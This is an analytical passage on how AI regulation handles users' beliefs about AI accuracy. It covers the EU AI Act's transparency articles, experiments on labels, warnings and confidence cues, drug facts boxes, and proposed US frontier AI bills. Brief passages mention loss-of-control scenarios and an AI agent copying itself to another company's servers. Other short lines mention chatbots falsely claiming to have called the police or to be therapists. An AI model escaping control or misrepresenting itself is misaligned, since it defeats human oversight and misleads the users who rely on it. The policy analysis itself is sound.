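Article 13 comes closest to dealing with the perception gap. A high-risk system must come with instructions that state its intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy and the circumstances that could change that level. The instructions must also describe foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. The provider of a hiring tool might therefore have to disclose that the tool is less accurate for applicants who trained abroad.

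The instructions go to the "deployer", a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal activity. An employer that buys the hiring tool is the deployer. A self-employed recruiter would be both deployer and end user. Someone who uses an AI system only for personal activity is not a deployer, and so is not entitled to the instructions. Job applicants are not entitled to the instructions either, though another article requires the employer to tell them that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them.

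Even correct accuracy figures can mislead users. Suppose 10 of 200 applicants are suitable for a job, and the tool correctly classifies 90% of the suitable applicants and 90% of the unsuitable ones. It will recommend 9 suitable applicants and 19 unsuitable ones. The tool is 90% accurate, but only 32% of the people it recommends are suitable. A recruiter who expects 90% of them to be suitable has a perception gap of 58 percentage points.

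Article 13 gives an authority some grounds to object, because it requires the instructions to be "comprehensible to deployers" and, where applicable, to help them interpret the system's output. A careful provider would explain what the 90% means for a list of recommendations. But the article doesn't require the provider to give the instructions to a few recruiters and ask how many of the 28 people they expect to be suitable.

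Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Few laws mention this bias so directly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this attempt to "de-bias" human oversight.

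It is unclear how an authority would check whether a recruiter is aware of automation bias. A provider could put a warning on the first screen, and the recruiter could agree with it and still accept every recommendation. A warning also wouldn't reduce the effort of correcting errors, which contributed to overreliance in the annotation experiment described earlier. It would be better for the provider to insert some applications with known errors and record how many the recruiter catches. Article 14 would allow this but doesn't specifically require it.

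The amendments also weakened a broader duty in Article 4, which had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The European Union said the old duty was unsuitable for some organisations and burdensome for small firms. That is plausible, but an employer can now more easily comply by offering a course, regardless of what its recruiters learn.

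### Notices about chatbots and AI-made content

Article 50 applies to many more products than Articles 13 and 14, because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* say the aim of Article 50 is that people should know when they are dealing with AI, so that they can "calibrate their trust and reliance" on it.

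That is very close to the idea of a calibrated belief, but the notice gives people only part of what they would need to form one. Learning that an assistant is an AI system helps someone judge its reliability only if they already know how reliable such systems are at the task. Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment misjudged ChatGPT even though they knew it was an AI system. An assistant could also introduce itself as AI, as Article 50 requires, and then falsely claim to have called the police.

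The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the provider must design the system so that people learn from the start of their first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to an average person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The provider may judge for itself what such a person would notice, without asking real users, some of whom will be children, frightened or in a hurry.

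The Commission takes a more realistic view of the audience for deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that could falsely seem authentic. Anyone who publishes one professionally must label it, and the guidelines take account of who is likely to see it and what they expect. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that, in the draft guidelines, the deepfake test was based on the mixed audience actually exposed, while the chatbot test was based on an average member of the target audience. The Commission could have used the broader test for both, since people who are easily fooled by a video may also be easily fooled by a chatbot.

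Publishers must also label AI-made text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed it or a responsible editor has approved it. A spelling check doesn't count as review. This exception has some connection with accuracy, because a knowledgeable reviewer may catch errors. But readers can't judge accuracy from the label, since a correct article about vaccines carries the same one as a dangerous article.

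Providers of generative AI must also put machine-readable marks in its output. The marks can help platforms detect AI-made pictures, but people viewing the pictures won't see them. Source code and very short sequences of text or numbers don't need marks. Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data must inform the people exposed to it, though Article 50 doesn't require them to explain why they use it.

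The European Commission adopted its final guidelines on Article 50, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the article took effect. The guidelines on high-risk systems are still a draft, and neither document is binding.

A voluntary code of practice covers the hidden marks and visible labels, but not the notice that a person is talking to a chatbot. The Commission has judged the code adequate, and companies that sign it can use it to show how they comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way and may receive more requests for information.

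Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The law firm Paul Weiss gives a later date of 2 February 2027 for making watermark detection work across different systems. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A company could be fined for failing to tell users that its chatbot is AI, but Article 50 contains no penalty for letting them believe that the chatbot is always right.

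### Documentation for firms that build on a model

Many people use general-purpose models through another company's product, such as a tool for legal research. Under Article 53, the model's provider must give that company documentation that enables "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The duty has applied since August 2025, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

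The minimum contents, set out in Annex XII of the Act, include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, size, licence, types of input and output, and some information about its training data. They don't include error rates or known weaknesses. A provider might still have to disclose these to give a good understanding of the model's limits, but the company asking for them would have to rely on that general requirement.

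The provider must also document how it tested the model and what it found, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. The public gets only a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of freely available open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category with further duties for the most capable models.

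Under these articles, a lawyer could use a legal research tool without ever being told its error rate. Annex III covers systems that courts use to research facts and law, but not those that lawyers use to prepare a case, so Articles 13 and 14 would not apply to a tool sold only to law firms. The Article 50 notice would only disclose that the tool is AI, which the lawyer already knows. The tool's maker would receive documentation about the underlying model, but Article 53 doesn't require it to pass any of this on. General consumer and advertising law would still forbid false claims about the tool, but would not normally require its maker to publish how often the tool invents cases.

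### Whether anyone must test what users understand

None of these four articles requires a provider to test what users have understood. Article 13 requires comprehensible instructions, Article 14 requires a design that enables awareness, and Article 50 relies on an imagined average person. The Act's article on risk management requires providers to consider the knowledge and training they can expect of deployers, but not to measure either.

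The Commission could probably go further without changing the law. The FDA's label studies are based on a similarly short phrase in US drug law, and the details of what "comprehensible to deployers" requires are still undecided. The Commission plans more guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and most of the technical standards are unfinished. According to the European Parliament, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

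A standard could, for example, recommend that the maker of a hiring tool show its instructions to a sample of recruiters and ask how many of the recommended applicants they expect to be suitable. If most recruiters answered nine in ten and the true figure was lower, the maker could rewrite the instructions. Such a test would help with high-risk systems, but Article 13 gives no basis for a similar test of an ordinary chatbot that people use at home.

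## Experiments on whether disclosures change what users believe

The AI Act makes companies tell people that a chatbot is a machine, but it doesn't require anyone to find out whether the notice changes what people expect of the chatbot. Researchers have run many experiments on disclosures, meaning labels, warnings, disclaimers and other notices about what a product is or can't do. Short, general disclosures have mostly had small effects. Specific figures and quick feedback have had much larger effects, but they are harder to provide for a product with thousands of uses.

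### Noticing, understanding, believing and acting

A user can notice a warning, understand it, change their belief about the product, or change what they do. Researchers often measure only one of these and judge the warning a success or failure on that basis.

A lawyer might expect every citation from a chatbot to be genuine when only 95 in 100 are. If they read the line "AI can make mistakes", they have noticed the warning. If they realise that the mistakes include invented cases, they have understood it. If they now expect about 95 in 100 citations to be genuine, their belief has changed. If they start looking the cases up, their behaviour has changed too.

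A warning can fail to affect users at several steps, and these losses multiply. Suppose half of users notice a warning, 80% of those understand it, half of those change their expectations, and half of those check the AI's output more. Then only 10% of all users would check more, but a researcher who showed everyone the warning and tested only whether they understood it would report a success rate of 80%.

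People can also act as though they believe a disclosure when they don't. A lawyer may look up every case a chatbot cites because their firm requires it, while still thinking the chatbot never invents any. And even when a disclosure changes a belief, the new belief may not be more accurate.

### Labels that say AI made the content

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Labeling the messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

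Nearly everyone who saw the AI label (94.6%) believed it, while only 31% of those who saw no label thought AI had written the message. But the label didn't change how persuasive the messages were. On average, the messages moved people's views of the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The label didn't significantly change ratings of the message's accuracy either.

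This is weaker evidence against labels than it seems. The label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any suspicion, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages. A reader who was persuaded by a sound argument despite the label wasn't making a mistake.

A larger experiment, reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), did find an effect on perceived accuracy. The researchers showed an article about universal basic income to 3,861 British adults drawn at random from postal addresses. For about half, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but didn't change support for it.

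The effect was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about the technology, so the same label may have less effect now.

Other results are mixed. A survey of the research, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. In another, people rated an AI author as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

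Labels can also mislead people about content that has no label. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half the posts had AI-made images and half had human-made ones, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half. The control group saw no labels. The other participants saw labels on AI-made images, but for some of these participants, a third of the posts had the wrong labelling.

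People rejected false claims with AI-made images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people in the label groups were also more likely to believe false claims next to human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims next to AI-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels, though the difference was only just statistically significant. They apparently took a label about how an image was made as a sign of whether the claim beside it was true.

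The first of these side effects is known as the implied truth effect in research on misinformation warnings. It could easily occur with chatbots. If a warning appears only on answers about health and law, users may assume that someone has checked the other answers.

A label's effect also depends on what it warns about. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels about how content was made with labels about its potential to mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the label about AI origin had little effect by itself on whether people intended to engage with a post. Labels about the potential to mislead were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. The notices that Article 50 of the AI Act requires are mostly about origin.

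### General warnings that a chatbot can err

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a warning, like those in commercial chatbots, that reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. About 400 Americans across four groups answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many objects were in two pictures. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had selected the advice so that about half of it was good and half was bad. Correct answers earned a small bonus, so the experiment measured what people did as well as what they thought.

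The warning seems to have helped on the logic questions. When people's first answer differed from the advice, they followed wrong advice 44% of the time with the warning and 56% without it, and right advice 71% of the time with the warning and 66% without it. Neither change was clearly significant by itself, but the ratio between the two rates improved significantly. The warning didn't significantly change that ratio on the estimation task, and final accuracy didn't improve significantly on either task.

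Each participant saw the warning only four times, while a regular chatbot user may see it thousands of times. Bo and colleagues suspect that the warning's effect would fade. A 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues gives this some support. It found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a computer security warning.

There is very little direct evidence on how repetition affects AI warnings. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, suggests that people stop noticing standard disclaimers, but the study had only 52 participants and didn't follow them over time. Participants read short paragraphs of advice with no disclaimer or with one in small print, in bold or in a banner, then rated how much the advice had influenced them. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference.

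Participants' ratings of the disclaimer's influence are hard to trust, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 among those who saw the bold one. People apparently can't reliably report how much a warning affects them, so regulators shouldn't rely on self-reports. Some participants also took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more because of it, but the sample is too small to tell how common this is.

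A longer disclosure can lower trust more than a short one. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 Americans five sample conversations about health. Of these participants, 116 saw only the usual one-line warning under the chat. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each of which described a risk, showed an unsuitable answer and explained what was wrong with it.

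Trust in chatbots for health information averaged 3.13 on a five-point scale among people who saw the usual disclaimer line and 2.73 among those who saw cards describing risks. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how language models work had no clear further effect, which counts against the idea that people need to understand the technology before they can judge it.

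The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot, although Zhou and colleagues had hoped they would. Some loss of confidence might have been an improvement, because among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew less about language models were more confident. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone's decisions got better.

People seem to have applied the cards selectively. They became less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions and for help with a disability, but they still preferred a chatbot for emotional companionship. The participants were paid and had to spend at least five seconds on each card, whereas people signing up for a chatbot would probably click through as fast as they could.

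### Uncertainty stated with each answer

A general warning doesn't help a user decide which answers to doubt. In 2024 Kim and colleagues tested warnings attached to particular answers, with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but") had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

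Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran a much larger test of such cues. They showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of one question and answer, about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most also saw a cue of high or low confidence, given as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence. They varied the confidence shown independently of whether the answer was right, so the experiment shows whether such cues change beliefs, but not whether accurate ones would help.

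People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62, a small difference given that the confidence percentages were 55 points apart. The type of indicator also affected trust slightly at first, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, whose answers suggest one reason for the weak response. Some thought "85% confident" meant an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was right, or that 85% of it came from the source. One person took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so they wouldn't need to. Confidence figures are meant to encourage users to check answers, but this interpretation could make them less likely to do so.

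*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which showing users an AI system's uncertainty, which is supposed to make them more careful, may have made them less so. When the system showed its uncertainty about the relations stated in an answer, people opened fewer links and did fewer web searches. When it showed uncertainty for small pieces of text, such as single words, people agreed with the AI more often.

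Uncertainty cues can also make people reject good answers. Bo and colleagues highlighted the words GPT-4o had given a low probability. On the logic questions, this reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed from 56% to 38%, and the share of right advice they followed from 66% to 52%, though the second drop could be due to chance.

If both changes are real, whether highlighting helps depends on how often the advice is right. Call that share r, and count only questions on which the user's first answer differs from the advice. The share of correct decisions about whether to follow it is

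0.66r + 0.44(1 − r) without highlighting, and

0.52r + 0.62(1 − r) with highlighting.

People decide correctly equally often with and without highlighting when the advice is right about 56% of the time. If the advice is right 90% of the time, they decide correctly in 64% of cases without highlighting and only 53% with it. Highlighting could therefore protect users of a poor model but harm users of a better one, so a regulator who required it based on tests of an old model might have to withdraw the requirement when the model improved.

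### Accuracy figures and feedback

Companies could also publish how often a system is right overall. In 2019, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach found that a system's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it, but that the size of the effect depends on the accuracy they then observe. Adjusting trust to observed accuracy is reasonable if people see enough examples, but chatbot users often don't, and most can't tell which answers were wrong.

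*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much users' trust in a model depends on finding out whether it was right. In one experiment, 420 students answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability. About half of them then discussed five of the questions with a language model. For each student, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been confident about. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

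| Share of students persuaded to give up a correct answer | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students relied much less on the model that had been wrong when they received feedback, but without feedback the model's record made no significant difference. The instructions in these experiments warned that the advisor might not always be correct and told students to think critically. Every group received this warning, so the experiments can't show whether it helped, but without feedback it clearly wasn't enough to make students discount a model that had been wrong four times in a row.

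Feedback also had a drawback, because students who learned that the model had been right four times were the easiest to mislead on the fifth question. Their trust was reasonable, since four right answers are evidence of a good advisor, but it left them less prepared for an error. A practice session in which a chatbot does well could have the same effect on new users.

An earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues shows why beliefs and behaviour need separate tests. It involved 128 students, none of whom received feedback. Afterwards, they rated how often the model had been wrong on a seven-point scale. Those with the always-wrong model gave an average rating of 4.0, compared with 3.0 for those with the always-right one, so the students had some awareness of the model's accuracy. But the two models were almost equally persuasive in the final conversation, at 89% and 90%.

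Outside experiments, people often ask a chatbot questions because they don't know the answers, and they may not find out whether it was right until months later, if ever. A developer could offer practice questions with known answers, but what users learned from one task might not apply to another. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, many participants kept using ChatGPT too widely even after repeated feedback on a single kind of task.

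### Reminders that a companion is not human

New York and California require reminders for companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner over many conversations. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. This reminder must be given at the start of an interaction, though it need not be given more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

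California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. An adult in California who knows that their companion is software may therefore never see a reminder. Both laws also require operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide.

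The reminders will probably correct users who think they are talking to a person, since nearly everyone in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues believed the AI label. But lawmakers also worry about people who know their companion is a machine and become dependent on it anyway.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in February 2026 that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot may not help them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports their concern that reminders could worsen the distress of users who are already isolated. According to The Independent, they also point out that some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. Reminding these users that the chatbot isn't human confirms the reason they are attached to it.

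WUWM (2026) reports a concern that reminding users they are talking to a machine may lead them to make more intimate disclosures, which don't have the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, people disclosed slightly more to a chatbot that introduced itself as human, even when they knew it wasn't. This seems to suggest that a reminder might instead reduce disclosure. But one introduction is quite different from repeated interruptions during an emotional conversation, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

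Laestadius and Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper, not a trial, and MSUToday (2026) reports that they want research on how reminders affect dependence and how best to word them. Lawmakers don't seem to have had a trial of reminders every three hours to rely on either. Someone in New York who uses a companion every day could see at least 365 notices a year, and nobody seems to have measured whether people still notice them after that many.

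### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors then at Dartmouth, developed a disclosure that worked much better. American advertisements for prescription drugs carried a long "brief summary" of risks but usually no figures on how well the drug worked. Their drug facts box replaced the summary with a one-page table comparing what happened to people who did and didn't take the drug. Dartmouth Medicine compares it to the nutrition label on food. The advertisements in the trials used real data with invented drug names.

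HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* describes two trials from 2009 with adults aged 35 to 70. In one, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which worked much better than the other. When asked which they would take for bothersome heartburn, 68% of those whose ads included a drug facts box chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those whose ads had the usual summary.

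The other trial, with 219 people, covered drugs for preventing heart disease, including a statin, and came closer to measuring the perception gap. With the box, 72% correctly stated how much the statin reduced risk, compared with 9% without it. Most people without the box overestimated the benefit, and 65% did so by a factor of ten or more. The box corrected this large overestimation, at least during the trial. The choice of heartburn drug was hypothetical, so these trials don't show what patients would have taken.

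Unlike "AI can make mistakes," which only warns of limits, the box gave readers the size of the drug's benefit for one use, and they could compare it with what would happen without the drug. The figures also already existed, because companies have to run trials before the FDA will approve a drug, and the drug would stay the same after people had read them.

A legal research tool could have a similar box. It might state that 95 in 100 citations were genuine in last month's test and show the figure for a conventional database alongside. For a general chatbot, someone would have to choose which tasks to test and update the figures with each model.

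A facts box for a health chatbot should report how well people do with the chatbot's help. The Oxford trial of health chatbots showed that people using a model can do far worse than the model does alone, so a box with the model's own score would create the overestimation it was supposed to prevent. Drug trials avoid most of this problem because they measure what happens to patients.

### The dispute over mandatory disclosure

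The best-known critics of mandatory disclosure are the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who made their case in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and then in a book. They argue that disclosure requires too much of everyone involved. It works only if lawmakers identify the right information, companies convey it well, and people read it, understand it and use it in a decision that they may not want to make.

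Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't blame people for ignoring disclosures. Each notice may be worth reading, but there are far too many of them, and every new one leaves people with less attention for the rest. They also don't think simpler language will solve the problem, because when a decision is complicated, a short notice must omit important information and a complete one will be too long to read.

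They argue that disclosure appeals to lawmakers because it costs the government little and offends hardly anyone, so it can take the place of rules that would protect people better. They would rather people get advice and ratings from experts than more raw information.

One reply is that short disclosures may work even if long ones fail. Ryan Bubb, another law professor, argued in a 2015 review of the book that the best design for disclosure was still an open question. The drug facts box supports his view by showing that a short summary of a complicated subject can correct a mistaken belief.

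Disclosure could plausibly work even if few customers read it, though the best-known evidence for this is in doubt. If AI companies had to publish how often their models invent legal citations, journalists would compare the figures and companies would have a reason to improve them. The standard example of this effect is Los Angeles County, which made restaurants display hygiene grades from 1998. Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. But in 2019 Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and found no convincing evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

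The experiments on AI mostly support Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism of the kind of disclosure companies now use, a single sentence that is the same for every answer. They give less support to rejecting disclosure in general, because even the warning Bo and colleagues tested may have prevented some mistakes at almost no cost. The political argument is harder to test. If a regulator accepted the warning under the chat box as a reason not to ask for citation checks or other safeguards, that decision could do more harm than the warning did good.

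### How large the effects are and how long they last

The results are easier to compare as shares of the scale or of the people in each experiment.

| Disclosure | What researchers measured | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI label on a policy message | Support for the policy | 0.1% of the scale, probably chance |
| AI label on a news article | Perceived accuracy | 4% of the scale |
| High instead of low stated confidence | Perceived accuracy | 4% of the scale |
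| Cards describing risks | General trust | 10% of the scale |
| Warning to verify, logic questions | Following wrong advice | 12 percentage points, uncertain |
| Drug facts box | Knowing a statin's benefit | 63 percentage points |

The figures in percentage points are shares of people or decisions, so they aren't directly comparable with results measured on scales. Still, the drug facts box had by far the clearest effect on what people knew, and it was the only one of these disclosures that gave them a correct figure for what they were judging. Feedback had the clearest effect on behaviour. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the good advisor was 46 percentage points more persuasive than the bad one with feedback, but there was no reliable difference without it.

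None of these experiments shows how long an effect lasts. The AI studies each took place in a single session, typically 5 to 30 minutes long, and measured the result immediately. A label on each answer might not need a lasting effect, because users see it every time, but they also learn to ignore a label they see repeatedly. A figure that users remember may be wrong as soon as the company releases its next model.

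## Proposed US approval of frontier AI, and what a test of user beliefs would add

None of the disclosures in those experiments was a condition for releasing an AI system. Congress is considering such conditions for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but its main proposals aim to prevent catastrophes and seem to leave out what ordinary users believe. That omission makes sense for most of the dangers the proposals address, but it leaves a lot of everyday overreliance on AI unaddressed. A test of user beliefs could reduce that overreliance if regulators designed it well.

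### What the proposals examine

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US proposals as they stood on December 4, 2026. The proposals, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What release would depend on |
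|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Meeting government safety standards |

MONITOR comes closest to the kind of approval the FDA gives drugs. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on December 3. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, promised oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development. Schiff (2026) had warned in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, about developers losing control of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

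Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, limit how fast capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers. Neither the announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions a test of what users understand.

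The original July text of the FRONTIER bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they identify and test for dangerous capabilities and how they decide whether to release a model. The framework's required contents include nothing about users' beliefs. According to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would also publish a report on each model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions by the time they released it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the act as mainly a "visibility bill".

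The July text defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. Suppose a health chatbot persuades 200 people in different towns to stay at home with chest pain, and 60 of them die. These deaths wouldn't count under the definition, however many there were, because each would be a separate incident and none would involve a weapon, a crime or an escape.

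One smaller bill, the CHATBOT Act, does refer to what users believe. It would forbid chatbot outputs and advertising that a reasonable user would take to imply a professional licence (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026). This would cover the chatbots that falsely claim to be therapists, and it treats a chatbot's output as the company's responsibility. But a chatbot could tell users it has no licence and still leave them believing it is right 99% of the time.

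The government's current practice also focuses on capability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes voluntary testing of models' cyber capabilities before release and reports that officials had considered mandatory review like the FDA's. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration already has a licensing system in practice, although the administration's June executive order disclaimed any intention to create one. If officials copy the FDA, they may adopt its tests of the product but leave out its tests of whether people understand the label.

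### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The EU already has binding duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to the most powerful models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example because of a model's reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER bill. The Commission can also designate models below that level, using criteria that include the number of users.

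Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The Commission can demand changes or order a company to withdraw a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in Europe and US states on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

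Article 55's wording could cover user understanding more easily than the FRONTIER bill's definition could, though it doesn't mention it. Systemic risks can arise from a model's use, and harm to public health doesn't have to come from one incident. The Commission could therefore argue that a chatbot poses a systemic risk if it gives millions of people false confidence about their symptoms. The company could reply that such errors aren't specific to the most powerful models, since weaker ones make more of them.

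The voluntary code of practice for these duties, published in July 2025, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, so it does not cover a user who innocently overestimates a chatbot's accuracy.

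### The case for examining capability alone

Someone who wants help with a weapon will do more damage if the model is good at giving it, and ordinary users' beliefs about the model barely affect that damage. Closing the perception gap could even be harmful here, because attackers could use accurate public figures on how well each model helps with cyberattacks to choose the best one. A regulator should therefore want some people, such as attackers, to underestimate some capabilities.

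Loss of control doesn't depend on ordinary users' mistaken beliefs either. If an agent copies itself to another company's servers, the harm is the same whether customers expected 80% or 99% accuracy. But the beliefs of the people supervising the agent do matter. An engineer who believes that an agent never makes mistakes may approve its actions without reading them, and the "meaningful human oversight" in SAFE AI would then provide little protection. CAISI could test for this by planting harmful actions for supervisors to catch, like the planted errors suggested earlier for recruiters.

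Harm from a catastrophic capability may also be impossible to undo. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can keep a copy. Mistaken beliefs usually do damage more gradually, so a regulator can often correct them after release. This difference is a good reason to require capability tests before release, even if tests of user beliefs come later.

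Capability is also easier to test than user beliefs, at least for ordinary tasks. An evaluator can run the same 1,000 questions on two models overnight, while a study of users needs participants, who may be tired, careless or unlike real customers. But testing for the dangers these bills address is harder than asking 300 people how many citations they expect to be genuine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one plan for frontier AI, points out that evaluations of severe risks would rely on methods that don't yet exist.

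The Institute for Security and Technology also expects a release requirement to work only as well as CAISI's staffing allows. User studies probably wouldn't be worth doing if they took evaluators away from tests for biological weapons. Congress could avoid this by assigning the studies to another body, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which already considers how reasonable consumers understand advertising.

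These arguments justify a capability test for catastrophic risks, but they don't show that testing capability is enough to approve a product that most people use to write letters, check symptoms and look up the law.

### A worked example

Suppose people ask a model 1,000 questions. Of these, 900 are common questions that it answers correctly 90% of the time, and each error does 1 unit of harm. The other 100 are rare questions that it answers correctly 60% of the time, and each error does 10 units of harm. Users can check any answer, which catches every error but takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm. They rely on an answer unchecked if they expect the model to be right at least 85% of the time on that kind of question.

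If users expect 92% accuracy on both kinds of question, they check nothing. The 90 errors on common questions cost 90 and the 40 errors on rare ones cost 400, for a total of 490. With calibrated beliefs, users still rely on the common answers but check all 100 rare ones. The total is then 190, with 90 from errors on common questions and 100 from checking.

Now the developer releases a better model, which is right 96% of the time on common questions and 70% on rare ones.

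| What users expect | Cost with the old model | Cost with the better model |
|---|---|---|
| The true rate for each kind | 190 | 136 |
| 92% on both | 490 | 336 |
| 80% on both | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If users' beliefs stay fixed, the better model costs the same or less for every belief in the table. But if the upgrade also makes calibrated users expect 92% accuracy on everything, the cost rises from 190 to 336, because false confidence adds 200 and better accuracy saves only 54. The scaling model described earlier produces a similar reversal.

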